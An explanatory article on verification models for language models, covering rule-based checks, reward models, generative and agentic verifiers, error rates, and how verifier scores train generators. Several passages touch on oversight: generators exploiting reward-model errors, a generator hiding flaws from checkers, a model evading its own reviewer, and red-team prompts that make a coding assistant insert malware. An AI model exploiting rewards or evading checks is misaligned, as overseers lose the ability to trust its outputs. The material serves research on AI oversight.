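# Verification models in the training and deployment of language models

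## What a verification model is and what it is used for

A verification model, or verifier, judges the output of another model, called the generator. That output can be an answer, code, a proof or, when the generator works as an agent with tools, an action such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email. The verifier takes the task and the generator's output and returns a judgement, either a number or a verdict such as "correct". Developers use these judgements to train the generator, to pick the best of several outputs, and to decide whether to release an output at all.

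A verifier can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a textbook's answer key, or a large language model that opens a set of financial spreadsheets and recomputes the totals. Developers training a model on mathematics usually have an answer key, because they choose the problems. At deployment there is almost never an answer key, since a user who had the answer would have little reason to ask, so the verifier has to work from the task and the output alone.

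### Kinds of verifier

A rule-based check is a program that judges an output by fixed rules, for example by matching an answer against a reference, running code against unit tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. Such checks take little computation and are repeatable, but they handle only the answer formats their designers anticipated. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that "2 hours" and "120 minutes" mean the same thing but fail a plain comparison. Developers therefore mix methods. The experiments in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) use exact matching for one set of factual questions, software that compares expressions by meaning for mathematics, test cases for programs, and a language model as judge for trivia, science and medical questions.

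A model can also write the program. In *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent must write an executable verifier for a given task. The researchers then run the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions that the agent has not seen. Until then, the agent can test its drafts only on solutions it has made itself.

A reward model is a language model trained to output a single number, called a score. The training labels often come from people who compare two responses and mark the better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) lists the Bradley–Terry rule as one training objective. Under this rule, if responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices. For mathematics, the labels can instead be "correct" and "incorrect", and the score then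 estimates the probability that a solution is right.

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade an output, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 20, without being trained as a verifier. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict or score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a step-by-step critique ending in "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They averaged this score over 32 separate critiques to reduce the effect of an error in any one of them.

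In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, a word problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each with 20% off for bundling. The bundle costs $16, so Tim saves 60 − 26 = $34. The generator's solution overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and answered 42. A reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier identified the faulty step in its critique and gave the solution a score of 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, but their generative verifiers also selected correct solutions more often than reward models did across the benchmarks in the study.

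The most elaborate verifiers are agents that run code, open files or look things up before judging. They matter most when the output is more than text. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies investment banking tasks in which the generator produces workbooks and slide decks. Two bankers judged 2,464 yes-or-no criteria by hand. One existing verifier, AutoRubric, judges only from the record of the generator's messages and tool calls. Another, Archipelago, uses text that a service extracts from the changed documents, but extraction can lose the structure of a spreadsheet's formulas. The paper introduces a third, Gandalf, which works in the generator's environment, opens the files in their native formats and recalculates figures, but is not permitted to alter what it grades. Using a cheap model, Gandalf matched the best competing verifier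 at a fifth of the cost.

Such gains come partly from the structured checking procedure, not only from tools. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that its agentic verifier, with Python removed, still did substantially better than the base model.

These kinds overlap. A prompted judge that reasons in writing before its verdict is also a generative verifier, and most agentic verifiers are prompted judges with tools.

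### Steps and results, scores and verdicts

Outcome verification checks only the final result, while process verification checks each step leading to it. Suppose a solution to Tim's problem contains the sentence "20% of $20 is $16, so the bundle costs $16" and goes on to answer 34. The sentence is false because 20% of $20 is $4, but the bundle does cost $16. Outcome verification accepts the solution, but process verification should reject it at that sentence.

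A model can reach a correct final answer even when some of its steps are wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right with a model that learned to imitate solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the first model and 22.3% for the second. Among solutions with correct final answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Human raters judged the steps, and their ratings varied a good deal from one rater to another.

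Judging steps takes more work than judging outcomes, because someone has to label each step or a program has to guess the labels, for instance by testing how often the generator still reaches the right answer from a given step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported that reward models trained with step labels chose better among 500 solutions to competition problems than models trained with outcome labels, at every amount of training data. Enthusiasm for judging steps had cooled somewhat by 2025. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes process verifiers as unstable and resource-intensive, and as no clear improvement on outcome verifiers for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which a generator's reward comes from a verifier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a generator can exploit badly specified step rewards more easily. Outcome rewards, however,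 don't show which step went wrong.

Verifiers also differ in whether they return a score or a verdict to accept or reject. A threshold turns any score into a verdict, but a verdict cannot be turned back into a score because it does not rank two outputs that both pass. Coarse scores also leave some outputs tied, though less often. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a standard prompted judge gave both outputs the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line. They reduced the ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the most likely one.

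Verdicts can also have more than two values. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic verifier that breaks a result into claims, runs a check for each required condition and stores the evidence. When the verifier cannot complete a reliable check, it reports "not verified" instead of a pass.

### One problem, eight answers

The three uses are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose a generator answers Tim's problem eight times. In the table, the reward comes from a rule-based check against the answer key, 34, and the score comes from a generative verifier that does not have the key.

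| Candidates | Answer | Reasoning | Reward | Training weight | Score without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 34 | sound | 1 | +1.29 | 0.97, 0.91 |
| 3 | 34 | one false step | 1 | +1.29 | 0.62 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 42 | overlooks "each" | 0 | −0.77 | 0.08, 0.03, 0.01, 0.002 |
| 8 | 36 | discounts Netflix too | 0 | −0.77 | 0.35 |

In training, the rewards update the generator. A common method compares each candidate with its group. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to groups of eight answers. Each candidate's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the correct candidates get a weight of +1.29 and the others get −0.77. The update makes the text of positively weighted candidates more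 likely and the text of the rest less likely. Candidate 3 gets the same weight as candidates 1 and 2 despite its false step. If all eight candidates had been right, or all eight wrong, every weight would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the problem.

A developer can choose an answer for a user with best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates and returning the one with the highest score. Here that is candidate 1, which is correct. If the candidates were instead scored by the reward model that gave 0.999 to a "42" solution, best-of-N would return 42 unless one of the correct candidates scored higher.

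Majority voting draws many answers and returns the most common one, with no separate verifier. For Tim's problem, it would return 42, because four candidates make that mistake and only three reach the correct answer, 34. It also needs answers that a program can match, so it works far better for numbers than for essays. Uesato and colleagues combined voting and scoring by adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer, which gives 2.50 for 34 and about 0.12 for 42.

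A gate is a verifier that decides at deployment whether to release an output, block it, return it for revision or pass it to someone else. With a threshold of 0.95, candidate 1 passes and the user receives 34. With a threshold of 0.99, no candidate passes, and the system must decline, try again or hand the question to a person. Declining can greatly reduce wrong answers. The best system of Uesato and colleagues gave wrong final answers to 12.7% of problems, and to only 2.7% when it could abstain on 30% of them.

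One verifier can do more than one of these jobs. Kwok and colleagues used theirs to select among agents' attempts, estimate a running agent's progress, and supply rewards during training.

### Why "90% accurate" does not describe a verifier

A verifier can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. The true-accept rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

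*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for two judges that screened the same 1,000 outputs for safety violations. Of these outputs, 917 were acceptable and 83 were violations. The last column adds a trivial verifier that accepts everything.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, accepted | 784 | 848 | 917 |
| Acceptable, rejected | 133 | 69 | 0 |
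| Violation, accepted | 20 | 36 | 83 |
| Violation, rejected | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| True-accept rate | 85.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| False-accept rate | 24.1% | 43.4% | 100% |
| Precision | 97.5% | 95.9% | 91.7% |

Judge B is "90% accurate" and lets through 43% of the violations. Accepting everything is more accurate still, and useless. The same thing happens wherever one class dominates: in the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, a verifier that always answers "met" is right 66.3% of the time. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the true-accept rate and the share of wrong outputs rejected. It gives 81% for Judge A, 75% for Judge B and 50% for accepting everything. (They count a violation as the positive case, so the precision of 41% that they report for Judge B refers to its rejections: 47 of the 116 outputs that it flagged were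 violations.)

A verifier's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, depends on how often the generator is right. A verifier with a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 10% is 90% accurate on any mix of outputs. If the generator is right half the time, 90% of accepted outputs are correct. If the generator is right on 5% of attempts, the verifier accepts 4.5 correct outputs and 9.5 wrong ones in every hundred, so precision drops to 32%. In general, if the generator is right with probability *p* and the verifier has a true-accept rate *t* and a false-accept rate *f*, precision is *tp*/(*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When the system returns any accepted candidate, this is also the precision ceiling, the highest accuracy the system can reach by drawing more candidates from that generator.

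The two error rates also vary with the problem and the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers and found that they recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems and caught weak generators' errors more often than strong generators' errors. An error rate measured on one generator's output may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another's.

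Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, and it is a property of the generator alone. For a problem that the generator solves with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) works through a case in which a small model solves an average competition problem 27% of the time. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them. With many more samples, coverage reaches 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43%. The candidates then nearly always include a correct answer, but the system lacks a way to identify it.

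### Origins and present use

Verifiers developed from reward models trained on human comparisons, a line of work that Uesato and colleagues trace to 2017. The term "verifier" became established in 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell correct solutions to school arithmetic problems from incorrect ones (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). Many researchers now use "reward model" and "verifier" interchangeably.

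All the kinds remain in use in 2026, though the balance has shifted toward verifiers that reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses rule-based checks and test cases to train on easily checked tasks. For tasks that are hard to check, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative verifier that grades against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The same network acts as both generator and verifier. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reasoning models trained on automatically checkable problems still go through large amounts of training with human feedback.

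Rubrics are now also used to grade agents. In the data of Dücker and colleagues, a single banking task typically has about a hundred criteria. Strong models generally apply rubrics well, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in their verdicts, especially on coding agents, and recommends testing a judge in the setting where it will be used before relying on it.

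## Four views on how much effort verifiers deserve

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between improving the generator and improving the checking. Researchers give four broad answers: put verifiers first, put generators first, put external checks such as tests and proof checkers first, or train one model for both jobs. Several researchers hold parts of more than one view. Some count human reviewers' hours as effort, while others count computing power or the engineering work of writing tests, so two people can recommend opposite splits without contradicting each other.

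### Verifiers first

Suppose a couple has to seat 30 wedding guests at three tables and has a list of 40 pairs who must not sit together. Checking a finished plan takes 40 look-ups. Finding a plan that works is much harder, because there are 3^30, or about 206 trillion, ways to assign the guests, and moving one guest to separate a pair may put another pair together. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, solutions are quick to check but slow to find. The formal version of this belief is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

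Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI (alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend), argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that this asymmetry is general and extends to everyday life. Buyers can tell which of two smartphones they prefer without being able to build either. Spectators can see who is winning a match that they could not play in. Companies judge employees in a small fraction of the time that the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be close to random. Even academic research, which is notoriously hard to judge, fits the pattern to a degree. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would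 agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviews are somewhat informative.

The essay also argues that people already rely on the asymmetry. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, purely human research would also struggle, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked. But Leike lists exceptions: a signature is easier to write than to authenticate, a generator that deliberately hides flaws may be much harder to check than an honest one, and reviewing code without running it could be harder than rewriting it.

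The case for putting more effort into verifiers needs two premises, that checking an answer is easier than producing one and that checking is the bottleneck. The first is not enough to decide how a developer should divide effort between the two tasks. If checking a seating plan takes two minutes, it may deserve only two minutes.

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, identifies human judgement as the bottleneck, because AI systems take on ever harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge does not rise. A person who reads a large codebase will miss bugs. But if a second model points to a line and names an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm the failure. With an assistant's help, people can therefore judge work that they could not judge alone. Leike proposes using this assisted judgement to train a stronger assistant, which then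 helps people judge harder work, and repeating the process. On this account, oversight of models more capable than their overseers depends on verifiers at every stage. Leike acknowledges the proposal's weak point, which is that people have to know when to trust an assistant whose work they can no longer check directly.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, concludes that human researchers should spend more and more of their effort reviewing research that AI systems produce, and less producing their own. The post also warns that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

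In later work at OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) restate the argument in terms of computing power. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, they describe a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that can read a whole project and run its code before commenting on a proposed change. They argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a wrong one usually takes a few targeted checks, so the same amount of computing power can achieve more in review than in writing. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz describes the aim as a race in which people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

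Verifiers may also be easier to improve than generators, because success at some checking tasks can be confirmed automatically and used as a training signal. For example, finding a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware is difficult, but confirming that a given prompt does so is comparatively easy. A developer can therefore train a specialist model by rewarding it for each confirmed prompt it finds. The specialist need not be as capable overall as the assistant it inspects.

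*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) turns the race into an economic model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks.) In the model, a firm can safely automate a task only if a machine does it for less than a worker's wage and an expert can check the result for less than the firm is willing to pay. More computing power lowers the cost of doing the task. The cost of checking is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *S* is the expert's accumulated experience and *t* is the time before a mistake becomes apparent. This time ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment, during which someone has to answer for the outcome. Hiring a more experienced expert lowers the cost of checking only if experience grows faster than the wage.

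Competition pushes firms to deploy machines for tasks they can do cheaply, even when nobody can afford to check the work. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, quotes Catalini: "If we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk." In the model, the resulting waste is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share that people can afford to verify, and *τ* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the agents' behaviour matches what people want. With 1,000 units of work, *s* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.9, the waste is 40 units. Raising either *s* to 0.8 or *τ* to 0.95 would halve it, so the equation alone gives no reason to prefer more checking to better agents. The case for checking rests on the premise that human expertise is the scarcer input, and that automation makes it scarcer by removing the junior jobs in which people acquire it.

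Catalini and colleagues' model emphasizes verification but gives only limited support to verification models. By verification, they mean human judgement of things that nobody has yet learned to measure. Once a program can do the check, as with a unit test, they reclassify it as ordinary execution. They want firms to invest in experts and in tools that show experts what an agent did. They call using AI to verify AI a "tempting shortcut", because a checker that fails in the same ways as the generator produces false confidence.

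### Generators first

A verifier can only choose among the answers it receives. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a case where this limited the results. A language model wrote plans for rearranging stacks of blocks, a program called VAL checked each plan, and the model tried again after each rejection. Within 15 rounds, the model solved 82% of the problems. When the names of the actions and objects were changed, it solved about 10%. VAL never passed an invalid plan in either version, so improving the result would have required a better generator or many more attempts, not a better verifier.

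Most verifiers make mistakes, so their precision limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compares a strong generator that answers once with a weak one that keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer. If the strong generator is right more often than the weak one's accepted answers are, the weak generator cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes.

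In the previous section's example, a 90% accurate verifier reached a precision of only 32% because the generator was right on 5% of attempts. Halving the verifier's false-accept rate would raise precision to 49%, and doubling the generator's success rate would raise it to 50%. But the stricter verifier rejects more answers, so the system would need about 11 attempts for each answer it accepts, compared with fewer than 6 with the better generator.

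Better generators also need less checking. If a generator is right 99% of the time, the original verifier rejects, on average, 9.9 correct outputs and 0.9 wrong ones out of every 100, or 11 correct outputs for each error caught. With a generator that is right half the time, the same verifier catches nine errors for each correct output it rejects. Similarly, in the model of Catalini and colleagues, better-aligned agents reduce the amount a firm should spend on checking. But deploying more agents raises that amount, and a generator that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million tasks.

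A strong generator may also make better use of a verifier. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired external verifiers with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its results suggest that such models propose better plans and also gain more from a verifier's feedback. If so, effort put into the generator and effort put into the verifier would reinforce each other. In some domains, however, a smaller, cheaper model in a loop with a verifier did as well or better.

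These arguments come largely from people who value verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that developers need much more accurate verifiers, and suggest treating verification as a research field with its own metrics and benchmarks. They argue that a mediocre verifier and a large computing budget can't substitute for a capable generator.

### External checks first

In the problem about Tim's subscriptions, a judge that overlooks the same word as the generator will also get 42 and approve the answer. Because of this risk, some people prefer tests, code execution and proof checkers, which do not depend on a language model's reading of the answer.

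Kambhampati and colleagues offer the most developed proposal, called LLM-Modulo. A planning request starts a loop:

1. The language model reads the request, for example a week's trip on a fixed budget, and writes a candidate plan.
2. A translation step, which a language model can also perform, puts the plan into the formats that a set of critics can read.
3. Hard critics check matters with a definite answer, such as whether the costs add up to less than the budget or whether each action is possible after the one before. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge style and preferences.
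4. A controller merges the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The objections can be as brief as "try again" or can list every fault.
5. The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

If the hard critics are sound, meaning that they never accept a wrong plan, the whole system is sound too, but whether it finds a plan depends on the generator. People help build the critics once for each domain and clarify the request once for each problem. They stay out of the loop because Kambhampati and colleagues fear that a person who keeps prompting the model will steer it to the answer without noticing. On a travel-planning benchmark, the loop raised performance about sixfold, but earlier prompting methods had reached only 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Where a conventional planning program can already solve the problem, it may be orders of magnitude more efficient than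 the loop.

Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the inference from P ≠ NP to language models. A conventional program checks a seating plan quickly because it runs a short procedure, 40 look-ups in the example. They argue that a language model does something closer to approximate recall of its training data, and that the amount of computation a problem requires in theory does not affect how well the model recalls. Unless developers train a model on corrections as well as correct solutions, there is no particular reason to expect its criticisms to be right.

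Early experiments seemed to support this view. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one at first. They had models answer, review their own answers and answer again, with no outside information. On 200 school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. The older GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose to 97.5%.

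Using extra copies of the model did not fix this either. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the arithmetic problems, producing nine responses in total, their accuracy was 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

In planning, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) found that a model did worse with its own criticism than with a sound external verifier, and attributed the difference to the model's poor verdicts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, then examined the parts of the loop separately. They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four kinds of puzzle. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring is the general form of the seating problem, in which points represent guests, lines connect guests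 who quarrel, and colours represent tables. Blocksworld is the block-stacking task, and the fourth puzzle is a disguised version of it.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in a single attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Solved with GPT-4 judging itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Solved with a program saying only "right" or "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
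| Solved with a program checking up to 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected in a separate test | 21% | 96% | 15% | 97% |

In the fourth row, GPT-4 received no feedback. It got the same prompt each time, and a program picked out any correct solution. Most of the gain therefore came from making many guesses and checking them reliably. Blocksworld was a partial exception, because the share of problems solved rose from 60% to 87% when the program named the first mistake in each plan.

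These results show that GPT-4 was a bad judge of such puzzles, but they are weaker evidence of shared blind spots. A judge with the generator's blind spots should accept the generator's mistakes, and on graph colouring GPT-4 wrongly accepted only 6.5% of the bad solutions. Its main failing was rejecting 113 of the 118 good ones. Its overall accuracy was 72%, lower than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting everything. In Blocksworld, judging its own plans helped. The experiments also used models from 2023 or earlier, which the researchers prompted to judge solutions but did not train to do so. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves accept that developers can train language models to verify plans, provided they give up the guarantee.

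External checks also have gaps. VAL guarantees that a plan is correct only relative to the description of the world it is given. Unit tests, as Stroebl and colleagues stress, often cover only part of what a program should do, so wrong programs pass them. No comparable program can check an essay. The case for external checks therefore depends on how much useful work people can write sound checks for, and Kambhampati and colleagues hope language models will help write them.

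### One model for both

The case for using a single model to generate and check answers starts from the overlap between the two skills. Someone who cannot do algebra will struggle to mark an algebra exam without the answer key, and it is hard to write a correct proof without ever noticing mistakes. If both skills draw on the same ability, then training one should improve the other, and a developer who builds separate models has to train much of the same knowledge into each.

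Chen and colleagues make a more qualified version of the argument, because they find that the benefit goes mainly from judging to solving. Training small models to solve mathematics problems did not make them correspondingly better at judging their own solutions, but training them only to judge made them about as good at solving as direct training did. They suggest that a model with better judgement can detect when its current solution is probably wrong, and so puts less effort into checks that change nothing.

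The judging exercise requires little extra setup. The model solves a problem several times, and a rule-based check labels each solution right or wrong. The model then judges a solution without its label and earns a reward if its verdict is right. Half of the solutions in each batch are correct, so a model cannot do well by always answering "wrong". Chen and colleagues propose either using this exercise before training the model to solve problems, or alternating between the two.

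The one-way benefit is some evidence against a single shared ability, since improving either skill should then improve the other. Chen and colleagues instead describe generating and checking as independent but complementary objectives. If so, a developer cannot expect a model to judge well just because it generates well, but can add that skill to the same model with moderate effort.

Using one model as both generator and verifier could also keep the verifier from falling behind the generator. OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues expect the general intelligence of both to rise together. DeepSeek also uses one network for both roles. The risk is that the model learns to evade its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in the agent's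 code and in code written by people. As of December 2025, they had seen no sign that the reviewer was weakening.

Joint training still needs external checks. The labels in Chen and colleagues' exercise come from an answer key, so a program determines what counts as a good judgement during training. They disagree with Kambhampati and colleagues mainly about what happens after training, when the model has to judge answers for which nobody has a key.

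### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to questions that experiments and deployment records can answer:

- When developers train a generator on a verifier's scores, does the real quality of its output keep rising with the score? If the two soon come apart, better verifiers are worth more, and so are checks that the generator cannot exploit.
- Does a verifier accept its own generator's mistakes more often than equally serious mistakes by an unrelated model? A large difference would confirm the worry about shared blind spots and count against using one model for both jobs.
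- At deployment, how many harmful or wrong outputs does a gate stop for each good one that it blocks, and how does that ratio change as the generator improves?
- How low must a verifier's false-accept rate be before a weak generator with many attempts can match a strong generator with one?
- Does checking remain cheaper than producing when tasks get harder, when the reviewer cannot run the code, or when the generator has learned to hide its errors?
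- How much of the work that people want from AI can tests, execution and proof checkers cover, and how many wrong outputs still pass them?
- For the same total spending on computing power and human time, which gives more correct answers: a better generator, a better verifier, or one model trained for both?

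## How a verifier's scores train a generator

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training on a verifier's scores adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score only sets the direction and size of the adjustment. It is not part of the generator's input, unlike a critic's objections in the planning loop of Kambhampati and colleagues. Once training ends, the generator can run without the verifier.

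### Human comparisons and a penalty for drift

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind. For such requests, developers train a reward model on human comparisons. If r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l the score of the other, training minimises the pairwise loss

−log( 1 / (1 + e^(r_l − r_w)) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the first response. If the scores are in the right order, with 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so training corrects a misordered pair much more strongly than it reinforces a correct one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score is meaningful only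 relative to other scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

A model can supply the comparisons too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. The earlier model judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, because language models tend to favour a response based on its position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. It also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to reward length.

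The generator then trains to raise the reward model's score. A reward model is most reliable on text like the text it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty when the generator drifts from its starting point. The generator maximises

average score − β × KL(generator ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as likely contributes 2.3, weighted by how often the generator now gives it. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, β = 0.5 multiplies the odds in its favour by 7.4, while β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. A developer who chooses a small β therefore relies heavily on the reward model's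 scores being right.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that longer training with them could lead the generator to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Keeping the accepted answers

The simplest way to train on a verifier's judgements, which researchers call rejection sampling, is to draw several answers per problem, discard the ones the verifier rejects and fine-tune the generator on the rest as if an expert had written them. In the problem about Tim's subscriptions, an answer key would keep the three solutions that end in 34 and discard the other five. Fine-tuning then makes all three more likely, including the one with a false step.

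DeepSeek used filtering between two rounds of reinforcement learning when it trained R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the developers selected the best of the model's own answers, mixed them with material on other subjects and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also trained its generator on the generator's own correct solutions, but only to teach it to put each step on a new line so that people could label the steps.

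Filtering keeps any wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. At the 32% precision calculated in the first section, the generator would train on about two wrong solutions for every right one. Easy problems also yield more accepted answers, so they are overrepresented in the training set unless the developer limits the number of answers per problem. Filtering in effect gives each accepted answer a weight of 1 and each rejected answer a weight of 0, so the generator never learns from the rejected answers what to avoid.

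### Grading each answer against its group

Reinforcement learning can give rejected answers a negative weight. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group comparison shown for Tim's problem in the first section. GRPO doesn't need the second network, which saves memory.

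Suppose the generator answers a problem eight times and a rule-based check accepts two of the answers. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or 0.433. The same formula as before gives each answer's weight, which researchers call its advantage:

- accepted answers: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- rejected answers: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

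The eight advantages add up to zero. Their sizes depend on how many answers pass:

| Accepted, out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare mistake on an easy one.

Every token in an answer inherits the answer's advantage. The training program then moves the weights so as to raise or lower the logarithm of that token's probability. The size of the push is

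advantage + β × (p_ref/p − 1)

where p is the token's current probability and p_ref its probability under a reference model, usually the starting model. If the token has become twice as likely, the second part is −0.5β. With the value that DeepSeek used, β = 0.001, that comes to −0.0005, which hardly matters beside an advantage of +1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so even this weak tether moved along with the generator.

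The program updates the generator several times from one batch of answers, and a limit called clipping keeps it from overusing the batch. With a clipping value of 0.2, the updates stop raising the probability of a token in an accepted answer once it is 20% more likely than when the generator wrote it. DeepSeek used a value of 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which lets a token become 11 times as likely. It reports that a low value stops many tokens from contributing to learning, while a high one can make training unstable.

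A striking early demonstration was R1-Zero, a model related to R1 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked solutions. The training gave equal weight to two rule-based rewards: one for a correct answer, checked against a key or by running code on test cases, and one for placing the reasoning between the right markers. At each of 10,400 steps, the model answered 32 problems 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A person marking one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to mark them all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Within about a year, leading models were scoring close to the maximum on such tests.

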